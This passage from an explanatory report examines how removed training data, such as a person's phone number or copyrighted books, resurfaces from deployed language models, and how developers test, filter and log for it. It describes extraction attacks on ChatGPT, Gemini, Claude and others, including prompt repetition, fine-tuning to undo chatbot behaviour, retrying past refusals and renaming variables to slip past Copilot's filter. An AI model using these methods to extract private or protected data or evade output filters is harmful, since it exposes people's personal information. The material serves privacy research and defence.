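An outside custodian could hold the list and the key, run the test and report only whether it found a match. This would keep the list away from the developer's staff, and withholding detailed probabilities would reveal less about other people. But another organisation would then hold the plumber's details, and the developer could give the custodian a different model from the one its customers use.

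Some researchers have proposed secure hardware or cryptographic proofs to show that a company ran its unlearning procedure. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor can verify only the procedure, because different datasets can produce the same finished model. Tang and colleagues cite later work in which a dishonest company could forge such proofs. Even a genuine proof would cover only the records in the forget set, so the custodian would still have to ask the model for the plumber's number in case the forget set left out a copy of her listing.

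## What happens when outsiders find the content after release?

Developers run or arrange most of the tests described so far, but people outside the company found some of the best-known leaks. They noticed strange output, worked out that it was training data, and told the developer. Three such findings, from 2023 to 2025, are fairly well documented publicly. In all three, the developers had relied on suppression rather than unlearning, largely by training the models to behave as assistants, and the outsiders got past it.

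### ChatGPT in 2023

On July 11, 2023, a researcher working on an unrelated paper noticed that giving ChatGPT a repetitive task could make it stop responding normally and produce unrelated text. Nearly three weeks later, the research team found that long stretches of this text matched a public collection of training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered more than 10,000 such passages for about $200 in usage fees.

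OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers built a nine-terabyte substitute from public datasets and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. To choose that length, they compared recent news articles with older web text. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that figure to be safe. Their count is a minimum because it leaves out any training text missing from their collection.

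Some of the output looked like personal information. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, a later version of the work, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic detector on 15,309 of these outputs, and it flagged phone numbers or email addresses in 9.5% of them. The detector makes mistakes, and the model may have invented some of the phone numbers.

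The usual tests would have missed nearly all of the text ChatGPT had memorized, because its chatbot training had hidden the memorization without removing it. When the researchers prompted ChatGPT with random snippets of Wikipedia, only 0.02% of its output was copied passages. A similar OpenAI model without the chatbot training produced about 40 times as much copied text.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a blog post about the finding, reports that a hundred million people were using ChatGPT each week and that, as far as the researchers could tell, nobody had noticed how often it could emit training data. Other researchers found the same odd behavior in early August, and engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox published work on a related oddity that summer, but neither group realized that the output contained training data. Readers usually can't tell a memorized paragraph from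 an invented one, so an absence of complaints is not good evidence of safety.

The researchers told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, after the 90-day wait that is standard in computer security.

### The fix and its sequel

OpenAI began blocking prompts that contained the repetition. In January 2024, Dropbox engineers found that a slightly different form of repetition still got through. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 responded with part of the documentation for a software tool, and GPT-4 with a passage from the Book of Genesis.

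Their evidence was weaker than the original study's. The documentation matched in four stretches of 11 to 43 tokens, all too short for the 50-token rule. The Bible passage was not an exact match, and text that appears on so many websites is weak evidence of how the model treats rare data. But OpenAI's confirmation that both were cases of training data extraction largely settles the matter.

Dropbox reported the problem on January 24, and by January 29 a wider filter was blocking the new prompts. OpenAI had asked Dropbox to wait 90 days before publishing but let it publish in March.

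Five days is a quick response, but both filters dealt only with the wording of the prompt. The researchers had warned about this in their November blog post, using the computer security distinction between an exploit, which is a particular way of attacking a system, and a vulnerability, which is the flaw that makes the attack possible. Here, the model had memorized text and could lose the behavior that kept it hidden. Blocking one prompt fixed neither problem, and Dropbox found another exploit within six weeks of the post.

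The 2025 version of the study describes a way to extract memorized text that a prompt filter would not stop. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 to continue documents instead of holding a conversation. The share of its answers that contained memorized text rose from 0.29% to 23.73%, and for GPT-4 the share rose from 0.97% to 20.46%. The two experiments cost $3 and $30. Nasr and colleagues thought this would be harder to patch without major changes to the fine-tuning service. The 2026 study that recovered books from fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests they were right.

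The most effective fine-tuning data were 1,000 passages that the first attack had extracted. After fine-tuning on these, 16.9% of GPT-3.5's output was memorized text, compared with 4.3% after fine-tuning on ordinary web documents. A developer's file of past leaks could help an attacker in the same way, which is another reason to restrict access to it.

The problem affected Google as well as OpenAI. Google released its Gemini models after the original attack became public, and the researchers extracted text from Gemini 1.5 Pro at a cost of $113. The text came from only 23 training documents, but several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, so Google could have known about the flaw before release.

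### Books from four commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue, after first getting past the refusals of two of the models. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

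| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of the continuation | Refused at first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, so common phrases can't explain the totals. As a control, they also tested a novel published after all four models had finished training, and none of the models could continue it. One control book is enough here because no model would produce 6,000 consecutive words of a novel by chance, but a test of phone numbers would need more controls.

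Harry Potter was among the worst cases. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and for one of the 13 books they recovered nothing from any model. The researchers had mostly chosen books that an open model was known to have memorized heavily, so the results are weak evidence about books in general. But Claude reproduced almost all of four books, two of which are still in copyright in the United States.

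Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of the four companies, because they tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly reported the single run that recovered the most. The experiments do show that Gemini and Grok went along with the first request, while Claude and GPT-4.1 refused it. For this book, getting past the refusal took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

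GPT-4.1's low score also understates what it had memorized. It refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text when they restarted from each chapter and retried after refusals. The model sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one, so a tester who treats one refusal as a pass could stop testing too early.

The researchers notified all four companies on September 9, 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By November 29, Anthropic no longer offered the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series in its chatbot. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

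Withdrawing a model stops people from extracting books from it, but Anthropic may have retired this one for ordinary commercial reasons, and the next model may have memorized the same books. A lasting fix is harder here than it was for the ChatGPT attack. A filter can easily recognise a prompt that is mostly repetition, but a request to continue a story looks much like normal creative writing.

### Reproducing the finding and looking for the cause

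Suppose the plumber sends the developer a screenshot of a chatbot's answer that contains her number. The developer first has to reproduce the leak. If the model prints her number in 1% of its answers, an employee who asks 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it. The employee might then wrongly tell her the problem has gone away.

To avoid this, the developer needs to know the date, the product, the full conversation and whether web search was on. It also has to test the version that produced the answer, which may no longer be in service. Ahmed and colleagues kept their experiments within about a month because commercial systems change so often.

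The right thing to look for depends on the finding. In the plumber's case, the developer would look for her number. In the ChatGPT study, the model produced over 93% of the recovered passages only once, so a developer who waited for a passage to reappear would probably have concluded that the attack had failed. A better test would count how often the method produced any memorized text.

Next, the developer should look for the cause. It can switch off search, as described earlier, to see whether the number comes from the weights. It can also search the training data for the number, which outsiders can't do. If the number is there, the developer should look for other people listed on the same page, because whatever exposed the plumber may have exposed them too.

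A filter is a sensible emergency measure, provided that the developer keeps working on the problem afterwards. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft's red team, gives an example from ordinary software. An outdated component in a video-processing application could have let an attacker reach internal systems. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network, so that a similar flaw would do less harm in future. The filter and the later unlearning update complement each other in the same way in the plumber's case.

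### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of red teaming and repair, which they call break-fix cycles, because a repair can introduce new risks. At Microsoft, the red team looks for problems and the product teams fix them. This probably helps, since people who have just written a fix tend to test it against the case they had in mind.

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes one such cycle for a family of small Microsoft models. The developers assembled examples of safe behavior, trained the models on them, scored the resulting versions and passed the best ones to the red team. They then used the team's findings to assemble the next set of examples. After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful responses on average to the red team's prompts.

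That figure is encouraging, but it is hard to apply to removed content because it covers harmful responses, not memorized text. The developers also built some of the training examples to correct failures the red team had reported, so part of the improvement may come from models learning to handle familiar cases.

A more relevant result in the same report comes from an automated test that prompted the models for protected content belonging to third parties. The finished Phi-3 models failed at least mildly in 24% to 25% of cases. Three competing models did worse, at 37% to 56%, but Microsoft's older Phi-2 also failed 24% of the time. Phi-2 is a different, smaller model, so this is not a proper before-and-after comparison, but it gives little sign that the cycle helped with this problem.

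Bullwinkel and colleagues aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth, and don't expect any of this to make a system perfectly safe. This approach works fairly well for novels, since few people will spend $120 and send hundreds of queries to get a book they could buy for much less. It doesn't work for the plumber, because a system can give out a phone number without being attacked, as one did to the people who called Fernando, the Spanish engineer. To protect someone in his position, the developer has to make the number appear less often in answers to ordinary questions.

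### Keeping the case as a regression test

Once the fix works, the developer should turn the finding into a regression test and run it on every later version. The test should include variants of the original prompt. A test made only from the 2023 ChatGPT prompt would have passed in January 2024 because the filter blocked that prompt, even though Dropbox's variant was still extracting text.

A more useful test file would hold the original queries, a range of variants, the settings, the scoring rule and a note of what caused the leak. The note matters because staff change, and someone who doesn't know why a test exists may delete it when it becomes inconvenient. The developer should also withhold some of the variants from the people who write the fixes, who may otherwise end up training the model to pass the test, as with the Phi-3 prompts.

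Testers who only reuse old material will miss some failures. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), attack strings that Microsoft's red team had generated on a Phi-3 model did not work on Phi-4. This is mildly good news for Phi-4, but a program had fitted the strings to the older model, and strings fitted to Phi-4 might have succeeded. For each major version, a developer needs to rerun the old tests and also look for new attacks.

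### Where can an outsider report a leak?

Dropbox emailed its findings to OpenAI's disclosure address, and OpenAI treated them as security vulnerabilities. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A bounty covers only what its rules list, and rules written for break-ins and stolen accounts may exclude model outputs. Paying per flaw is also awkward for memorization, because the company would have to decide whether 10,000 recovered passages count as one flaw or 10,000.

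*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who test in good faith, and a shared way to send each report to every developer the flaw may affect. Sharing reports this way would be particularly useful for memorization, since Gemini had a weakness first reported in ChatGPT.

Such channels suit researchers who already know what they have found, but Fernando began with a series of puzzling phone calls. A company that wants to hear about cases like his needs to pass ordinary privacy complaints from customer service to the people who run extraction tests.

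More recently, some developers have arranged for outside assessors to work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

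Unlike the researchers who studied ChatGPT, assessors with this kind of access might be able to search the real training data instead of a substitute, and to test the model as it was before its chatbot training. In their blog post, the researchers called for testing of that earlier version because chatbot training can hide what a model has memorized.

METR's task at Anthropic is to assess risks, incidents and practices, which is broad enough to include a leak of memorized data, but it is less clear that its six people will spend time on one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) dealt with how far AI is speeding up AI research. With questions like that to study, they are unlikely to look into a plumber's leaked phone number, though they are more likely to look into a leak of removed knowledge about dangerous viruses.

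### What developers keep back

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to safety because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

The first reason applies strongly to memorization, because a full account of a leak repeats the leaked content and may show others how to obtain it. Researchers withhold material for the same reason. Ahmed and colleagues published full comparisons of Claude's output with the original text only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are out of copyright.

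Commercial secrecy about training data is harder to defend here. Outsiders who don't know a model's training data can only estimate how much of it the model repeats. Nasr and colleagues suspect that companies keep this data secret partly to hide private or licensed material. If so, companies are most secretive about the data that people would most want checked.

METR's experience shows that a company can withhold a lot even from a report it has agreed to. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. Сизов reports that Anthropic can't veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR may say publicly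 whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

These rules would rightly keep the plumber's number out of a public report, but a developer could still disclose how many removed items it tested, how many came back, in which versions, and whether the fix held when someone tried variants. In the three findings described here, most of what the public knows about the fixes comes from the people who reported the problems. Dropbox described OpenAI's filters from the prompts the service rejected, and Ahmed and colleagues reran their own procedure and found that some systems were still vulnerable.

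## Can a developer watch live outputs for removed content?

Extraction tests and outside reports can both miss a leak, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers can also check every answer before it reaches the user. A program can search each answer for the plumber's seven digits, as in an extraction test. Checking for a passage is harder, because the model may reproduce only part of it.

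### How output matching works

The program first cuts the protected text into overlapping sequences of a fixed length, such as six words, and stores a fingerprint of each. A 14-word sentence gives nine sequences. As the model writes, the program looks up the fingerprint of the latest six words. If it finds a match, it can stop the answer, make the model choose a different word, or let the answer through and log the match.

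*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that makes the model choose again whenever the next token would complete a ten-token sequence from its training data. The filter reduced the number of training passages that a 6-billion-weight model reproduced word for word from more than 12,000 to four. It listed only sequences that appeared at least ten times in the training data, and those four were rarer. The filter could miss the plumber's page for the same reason, so a developer should add removed content to the list even if it was rare.

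The lookups are fast. One processor core handled 10,000 of them in about 50 milliseconds. To save space, the researchers used a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored sequence but sometimes reports one that isn't there. If f is the chance of such an error in each lookup, the table needs:

bits per stored sequence = ln(1/f) ÷ (ln 2)²

An error rate of 1%, which the researchers used, takes 9.6 bits. A 200-token answer contains 191 ten-token sequences, so at that rate the answer has about an 85% chance of at least one false match. A false match does little harm if the filter only changes a word, but false matches this frequent would make a filter that stops the answer unusable. Tripling the storage to 28.8 bits cuts the error rate to one in a million.

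More storage can't help when harmless text actually shares a phrase with protected text. Whether this happens depends on how long a match has to be. Suppose a protected novel contains the sentence "She mended burst pipes by candlelight while the whole street slept through the storm."

| Model's output | Longest shared run | Four-word filter | Six-word filter | Eight-word filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
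| The exact sentence | 14 words | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| "She fixed burst pipes by candlelight while the entire street slept through the storm." | 6 words | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| "Most passengers slept through the storm." (from a ferry report) | 4 words | False alarm | Passes | Passes |
| "Working by the light of a candle, she repaired leaking plumbing as her neighbours slept." | 1 word | Missed | Missed | Missed |

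A match length of six words works best here, but no single length suits all text. Ippolito and colleagues found that some ten-token matches were just the names of laws. Their filter also flagged 43% of the ten-token sequences in a set of Russian reference answers. The model's vocabulary was designed for English and split Russian words into many tokens, so ten tokens covered very few words.

Filtering for phone numbers causes false alarms too. If the developer protects 10,000 seven-digit numbers, about one in a thousand random seven-digit numbers, such as order numbers or phone numbers in other towns, will match one of them. Requiring the person's name to appear nearby would prevent most of these errors, but the filter would then miss an answer that gave the number without the name.

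### Filters in commercial use

Google, GitHub and Microsoft document filters of this kind, but they designed them for copyrighted text or public code, not for individual people's data.

Google's filter is part of the Gemini API, the service that lets other companies' programs use Gemini. When an answer comes too close to existing text, the model stops and the program receives the code RECITATION. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* explains only that the output "may resemble certain data". It advises customers to make the prompt more distinctive and raise the temperature. These changes may produce a complete answer, but they may also produce a near-copy that the filter no longer detects. Google's technical reference also describes a field that can list passages "recited" from copyrighted training material.

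The stop can be triggered wrongly when the text comes from the user. In *finishReason*, a post on Google's developer forum, the maker of a legal assistant complains that the stop repeatedly cut off answers about contracts, leases and court reports that users had uploaded. One complaint can't show how common this is, but a filter that checks only the output can't distinguish text copied from the weights from text copied from the user's document.

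GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, checks each suggestion against an index of public code on GitHub. It compares about 150 characters, including both the suggestion and the code around it. Users can block or allow matching suggestions. If a user allows them and accepts one, Copilot logs where the code came from and any licence it found. GitHub says that under 1% of suggestions typically match.

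GitHub rebuilds this index every few months and warns that it may leave out code from repositories deleted before a rebuild. That is reasonable for crediting programmers, but it makes the index poorly suited to catching removed content. If somebody publishes a password by mistake and deletes the repository, the password can drop out of the index while the model can still reproduce it.

Microsoft offers a service that other companies can use to check the output of language models. Microsoft sets different limits for different types of text, such as 11 words for song lyrics and 200 characters for a news article. The service's index of code stops at April 6, 2023. The text check returns a yes or no, and the customer decides whether to block or revise the answer.

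| Filter | What happens on a match | Record described | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | The answer stops | A stop code, and sometimes a list of recited passages | The company whose program sent the request |
| GitHub Copilot | The match is blocked or shown with its source | A log of accepted matches | The programmer |
| Microsoft's service | The customer blocks or revises the text | A yes-or-no result | The customer |

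Only GitHub describes a log, which is for the programmer. The three companies may well keep internal counts, but they don't describe any in this documentation.

A developer looking for resurfacing needs to count how often the filter blocks each item, because a filter that blocks leaks without recording them hides the evidence of them. If the filter usually blocks the plumber's number twice a week and then blocks it 200 times in the week after an update, the update has probably weakened the suppression, even though no user has seen the number. The log only needs to record which item was blocked, the model version and the date, so it doesn't have to contain the number itself.

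### The same content in different words

The main weakness of these filters is that they only recognise wording. In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues asked Copilot, with its filter switched on, to complete a well-known function from the video game Quake. The filter blocked the original version, but when the prompt used French variable names, Copilot wrote the function with those names and the filter did not block it.

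Text can get past the filter even when nobody is trying to evade it. Copilot's output sometimes did because it contained small errors or different capitals and spacing. In unfiltered models, counting close copies as well as exact ones increased the amount of memorized text found by up to a factor of two.

A filter can easily ignore capitals and spacing, but it would have to compare meanings to catch a translation or a paraphrase. Ippolito and colleagues warn that looser matching could cause many more false alarms. They also expected the problem to get harder as models improved, since a better model can restate the same content in more ways. Their models are now several generations old, so the problem is probably worse today.

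The plumber is fairly easy to protect because her number has only a few usual formats. A medical diagnosis is much harder. An answer could reveal that a woman has diabetes by mentioning the disease, her insulin or her visits to a particular clinic, and the wording need not match any sentence in the removed record. The developer could have a second model read every answer, but that costs more and introduces the judging errors described earlier. Dangerous technical knowledge is hard to detect for the same reason, since a method can be explained in many ways.

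### When the filter blocks a name

Making a filter broader can catch more leaks, but it can also block a lot of harmless text. In late 2024, when people asked ChatGPT "Who is David Mayer?", it stopped partway through its answer, erased what it had written and showed an error message, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about some people to protect their privacy, but later said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

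Users soon found other names with the same effect. Willison (2024) lists five, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had made false claims, and notes that several of those named had complained of defamation. Another was Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert who had described how to ask for the deletion of personal data. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that OpenAI responded to his request by blocking his name. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that OpenAI had fixed the David Mayer block while others remained.

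Most of what is known about these cases concerns false statements rather than memorized data, but the drawbacks would be the same. Blocking a name affects everyone who shares it and every harmless question about them. It can also draw attention to the people it is meant to protect, as it did when users pieced together much of the list of blocked names within days. The block covered only the ChatGPT apps, so companies that used the models through OpenAI's API could still get the names.

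Blocking the plumber's seven-digit number would do much less damage than blocking her name. The filter could also replace the number with a short notice and leave the rest of the answer intact.

### Searching the logs afterwards

A filter can look only for content already on its list. If the developer keeps a log of past answers, it can search the log when a new complaint arrives. For the plumber, this could show how many people received her number and which version of the model first gave it out.

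Reading a random sample of conversations is much less useful for a rare leak. If a service prints her number in 10 of a billion conversations, a sample of 20 million has an 18% chance of including any of them. The developer would need to sample about 300 million conversations for a 95% chance. Searching every log for her digits would find all ten, and closely reading the much smaller set of conversations about plumbers in her town might too. Random sampling makes more sense for estimating how often a model copies from a large collection, such as a newspaper's archive.

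The best public example comes from the copyright cases that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded business and education accounts and companies using the API. OpenAI offered to search for the relevant conversations itself, but the court made it hand over all 20 million, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

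OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word copies of the publishers' articles, or 1.2 per million conversations, according to OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The publishers' experts reported rates from 0.02 to 1.1 per million. The longest copies were 29 and 43 words. In a separate brief about books, OpenAI (2026) said the rate was no more than 0.7 per million and that typically a few dozen words were copied.

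These rates come from one side's brief, but the publishers' experts also found very few exact copies. A low rate can still mean many leaks on a service this large. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation a week, a rate of 1.2 per million would mean about 1,200 copied passages a week. The current rate could be quite different, since the sample is from older models.

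The count is also a poor measure of what the models had memorized. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it added a filter against such copying. Some of the 20 million conversations may date from after that, and any copying the filter blocked in them would be missing from the count of 24. The publishers' experts tried to force copying with more than 250 million prompts and, by OpenAI's account, recovered parts of up to 2.6% of the articles they tested for. The Times alone is suing over about six million articles, so even a small percentage could mean many articles.

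### The dispute over the sample

The publishers say the sample is unreliable. In a motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations and replaced about 10% of those chosen for the sample. PPC Land reported in September 2026 that the court had not yet ruled on the motion.

Replacing 10% of the conversations would not necessarily change the result much. For the true number of copies to be 48 instead of 24, the two million missing conversations would have to contain copies at about 11 times the rate found in the sample. This could happen if people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall tended to delete the conversation afterwards, but the tendency would have to be very strong.

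The redactions could matter more, because a few words blacked out in the middle of a copied paragraph can split it into runs too short to count as a match. OpenAI's first version of the sample had over 19 billion redactions, and the judge called it unusable. OpenAI later supplied a version with fewer, though the publishers say many remain. The problem would be worse for the plumber, because a tool that removes personal information from logs should remove her phone number. The developer therefore has to search for the number before cleaning the logs, or record the match when the model writes the answer.

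OpenAI told the court in May 2025 that it had no system for searching a large set of logs for specific content. In the motion, the publishers allege that OpenAI had already built one for an internal project called Giraffe, which also produced a filter against copying. They say OpenAI had assembled 78 million conversations by June 2023. Much of the testimony they cite is blacked out, and OpenAI told the court that the project addressed a different, though closely related, question. The lookup speeds that Ippolito and colleagues report make such a search at least technically plausible.

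Another limit is that, according to the motion, OpenAI keeps logs in a searchable form for 30 days before deleting or compressing them. If the plumber complains two months after the first call, the logs that would be easiest to check may already be gone.

### Models that other people run

None of this works for an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download. The developer doesn't see the questions or the answers, so it can't filter them, count matches or search old conversations.

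A company that runs the downloaded model can add its own filter, but it would need to know what to look for. The developer can't send every such company the plumber's number without spreading it further. A fingerprint of the number isn't much safer, because seven digits are easy to guess, but fingerprints of long passages are safer to share. The developer would still have to rely on each company to install the filter and report what it caught, and someone running the model on a laptop is unlikely to do either.

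## How often do developers run these checks?

There appears to be no published figure for how often developers check released models for content they have removed. Some developers publish memorization test results when they launch a model, and several groups have surveyed what developers disclose. But these surveys cover only what developers publish, so they don't distinguish developers that skipped the test from those that ran it and kept the result private.

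### What Google has published

Google has published some of the most detailed memorization tests. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the usual 50-token continuation test, run on more than 700,000 documents sampled from Google's training data. Google counted both exact copies and near-copies that differed by no more than 10%. The Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models memorized long text much less often than Google's earlier models.

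Google then checked the memorized passages from these models with a tool that detects personal information and found none. The tool tends to flag too much, so the models probably rarely repeated personal information under these conditions. The result is less reassuring for any one person. Even if the sample was random, finding no cases in 700,000 documents means the true rate could be as high as about four per million, by the 3/n rule of thumb. If the training data contained a billion documents, the models could still repeat personal information from up to about 4,000 of them, and the sample would have had only a 0.07% chance of including the plumber's page.

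This kind of test also works poorly for removed content. Google drew its sample from the models' training data, so the sample can't include pages Google had deleted before training. If the model learned the plumber's number from a copy on another site, the test would find it only if the sample happened to include that copy. A test for removed content has to start from a list of what the developer removed. Hayes and colleagues also recommend measuring the extraction of personal information separately, because such information is much more sensitive than most text.

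Google's other test is closer to a regression test, because Google has rerun it on successive generations of its models. It uses 3,750 prompts based on the repetition attack that outside researchers found in ChatGPT in 2023, and Google has run it on Gemini 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. The Gemini 2.5 models broke off from the repetitive task about 59% of the time. About 0.2% of those outputs contained memorized text, or about four per 3,750 prompts, and the text was often standard code or web content.

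Scores from different models can be hard to compare. *Gemma* (2024) describes how Google tested the first of its open-weight Gemma models with a method from its report on PaLM 2, an older model. This method gave Gemma a much lower memorization rate because Gemma's training data overlapped little with that of the PaLM models. A different estimate put Gemma's rate about level with PaLM's. A lower score for a new version may therefore mean only that the developer trained it on different text.

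Google found some potentially personal information in the first Gemma models' memorized outputs. A year later, it found none in Gemma 3's memorized outputs, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) contains no memorization result. It says only that Google filtered the training data to remove certain personal information and reduce the risk of "recitation", or repeating training text.

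| Model | Report published | Memorization test | Personal information in memorized output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | March 2024 | Reported | Some found |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | Reported | None found |
| Gemini 2.5 | July 2025 | Reported, with a second test based on the ChatGPT finding | None found |
| Gemma 4 | July 2026 | Not reported | Not reported |

Google may still have tested Gemma 4 for memorization, since Google says the models went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini. A published result would be especially useful because Google can't withdraw the weights once people have downloaded them. Google also released quantized versions, some with mixed 2-bit and 4-bit weights, and a test at full precision would not cover those versions. Google says it is committed to monitoring how people use its open models, but the report doesn't explain how Google can do this when the models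 run on other people's computers.

Neither Google's account of the Gemini 2.5 memorization tests nor its Gemma 4 report mentions an unlearning update, a repeat of the test after release, or how often Google runs such tests. If Google relied only on filtering its training data, it had no unlearning to recheck.

### What other developers publish

Google and Meta have both published such tests. *Gemini 2.5* cites several earlier audits of memorization, including one in Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models. A survey gives a better idea of how common these tests are.

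Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined what developers published when they released 186 models. They scored each release from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including privacy, which covered memorization, leaks of personal data, and attacks that infer facts about the training data. A score of 0 meant the developer reported no evaluation, 1 meant a vague mention, 2 meant a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 meant a result with enough detail to interpret it.

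The study's quarterly figures give an average privacy score of 0.28 out of 3, compared with 0.91 for sensitive content such as hate speech. The privacy scores for all 186 releases add up to 52, and any release with a reported evaluation scored at least 1, so at least 134 releases (72%) had no reported privacy evaluation. That includes all 22 releases from the second quarter of 2025. The average rose to 0.64 in the next quarter, the last in the study.

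The scores varied widely between developers:

| Developer | Average privacy score | Average score for sensitive content |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.27 | 2.00 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Meta | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| OpenAI | 0.47 | 1.29 |
| Anthropic | 0.11 | 1.33 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0.45 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 1.43 |

Anthropic's privacy score is consistent with a single vague mention in nine releases. Mistral and Z.ai reported no privacy evaluation for any release in the study. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their models, so it would be useful to know, before anyone downloads them, what those models have memorized.

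These figures probably overstate how often developers report memorization tests, because a developer could score points for another kind of privacy evaluation. They may also be out of date, because the researchers collected the reports between July and October 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and others have published system cards since. A developer with a low score published little, but it may have run tests that it didn't report.

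Reuel and colleagues also collected 248 sources that appeared after a model's release, such as research papers and public leaderboards. Developers produced only 37 of them. This suggests developers publish few evaluations after release, although the search focused on outsiders' work and could have missed some developers' updates.

Across all seven topics, outside evaluations averaged a score of 2.64, compared with 0.77 for the developers' own. This comparison favors the outside evaluations because the researchers found many of them by searching for a particular topic, which made a score of 0 on that topic unlikely. The developers' reports could score 0 on any topic they left out.

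### What the public learns after release

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they could disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use the models after release, and the effects of that use. Someone checking whether removed content has returned would want to know about both the training data and how the models are used after release.

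The 18-point fall partly reflects changes to the index. The researchers revised the questions, adding some about monitoring, and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI. But some of the decline is real, because a few companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published.

The index also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. Measuring that overlap requires searching the training data for known text, and a company would look for leftover copies of a forget set the same way. Companies may therefore have the tools to find these copies, but outsiders can't see how well they use them.

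System cards contain more information about testing before release. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that carried them out. Developers did about 350 of them (68%) themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Because these evaluations took place before release, even a complete set of system cards would not show how often a developer tests a model afterwards.

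In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Tanjaya and Pratt recommend that after releasing a model, developers share information about how people use it, support research on its social effects, report incidents and policy violations, and publish feedback from users. If a model gave out the plumber's number again, that could count as an incident. But a developer that never tested for her number would have no incident to report, and neither would one that tested every week and never found it. To tell them apart, the public would need a record of the tests as well as the incidents.

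### Why a developer might keep its results private

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from commercial and nonprofit developers in September 2025. One said that evaluations often happen only if they help a product succeed, affect business results or are required by regulation. Another said that companies run evaluations to reduce risk and decide how much of it to accept. An internal test is enough for that purpose, so the company gains little by publishing the result.

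Publishing could also hurt the company. One interviewee said of environmental costs that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything." The same reasoning would apply to a failed extraction test. The plumber would learn from a published failure that the company had not fixed the problem, and a similar result for a novel could help its author sue. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, and none of the published remarks is specifically about removed content.

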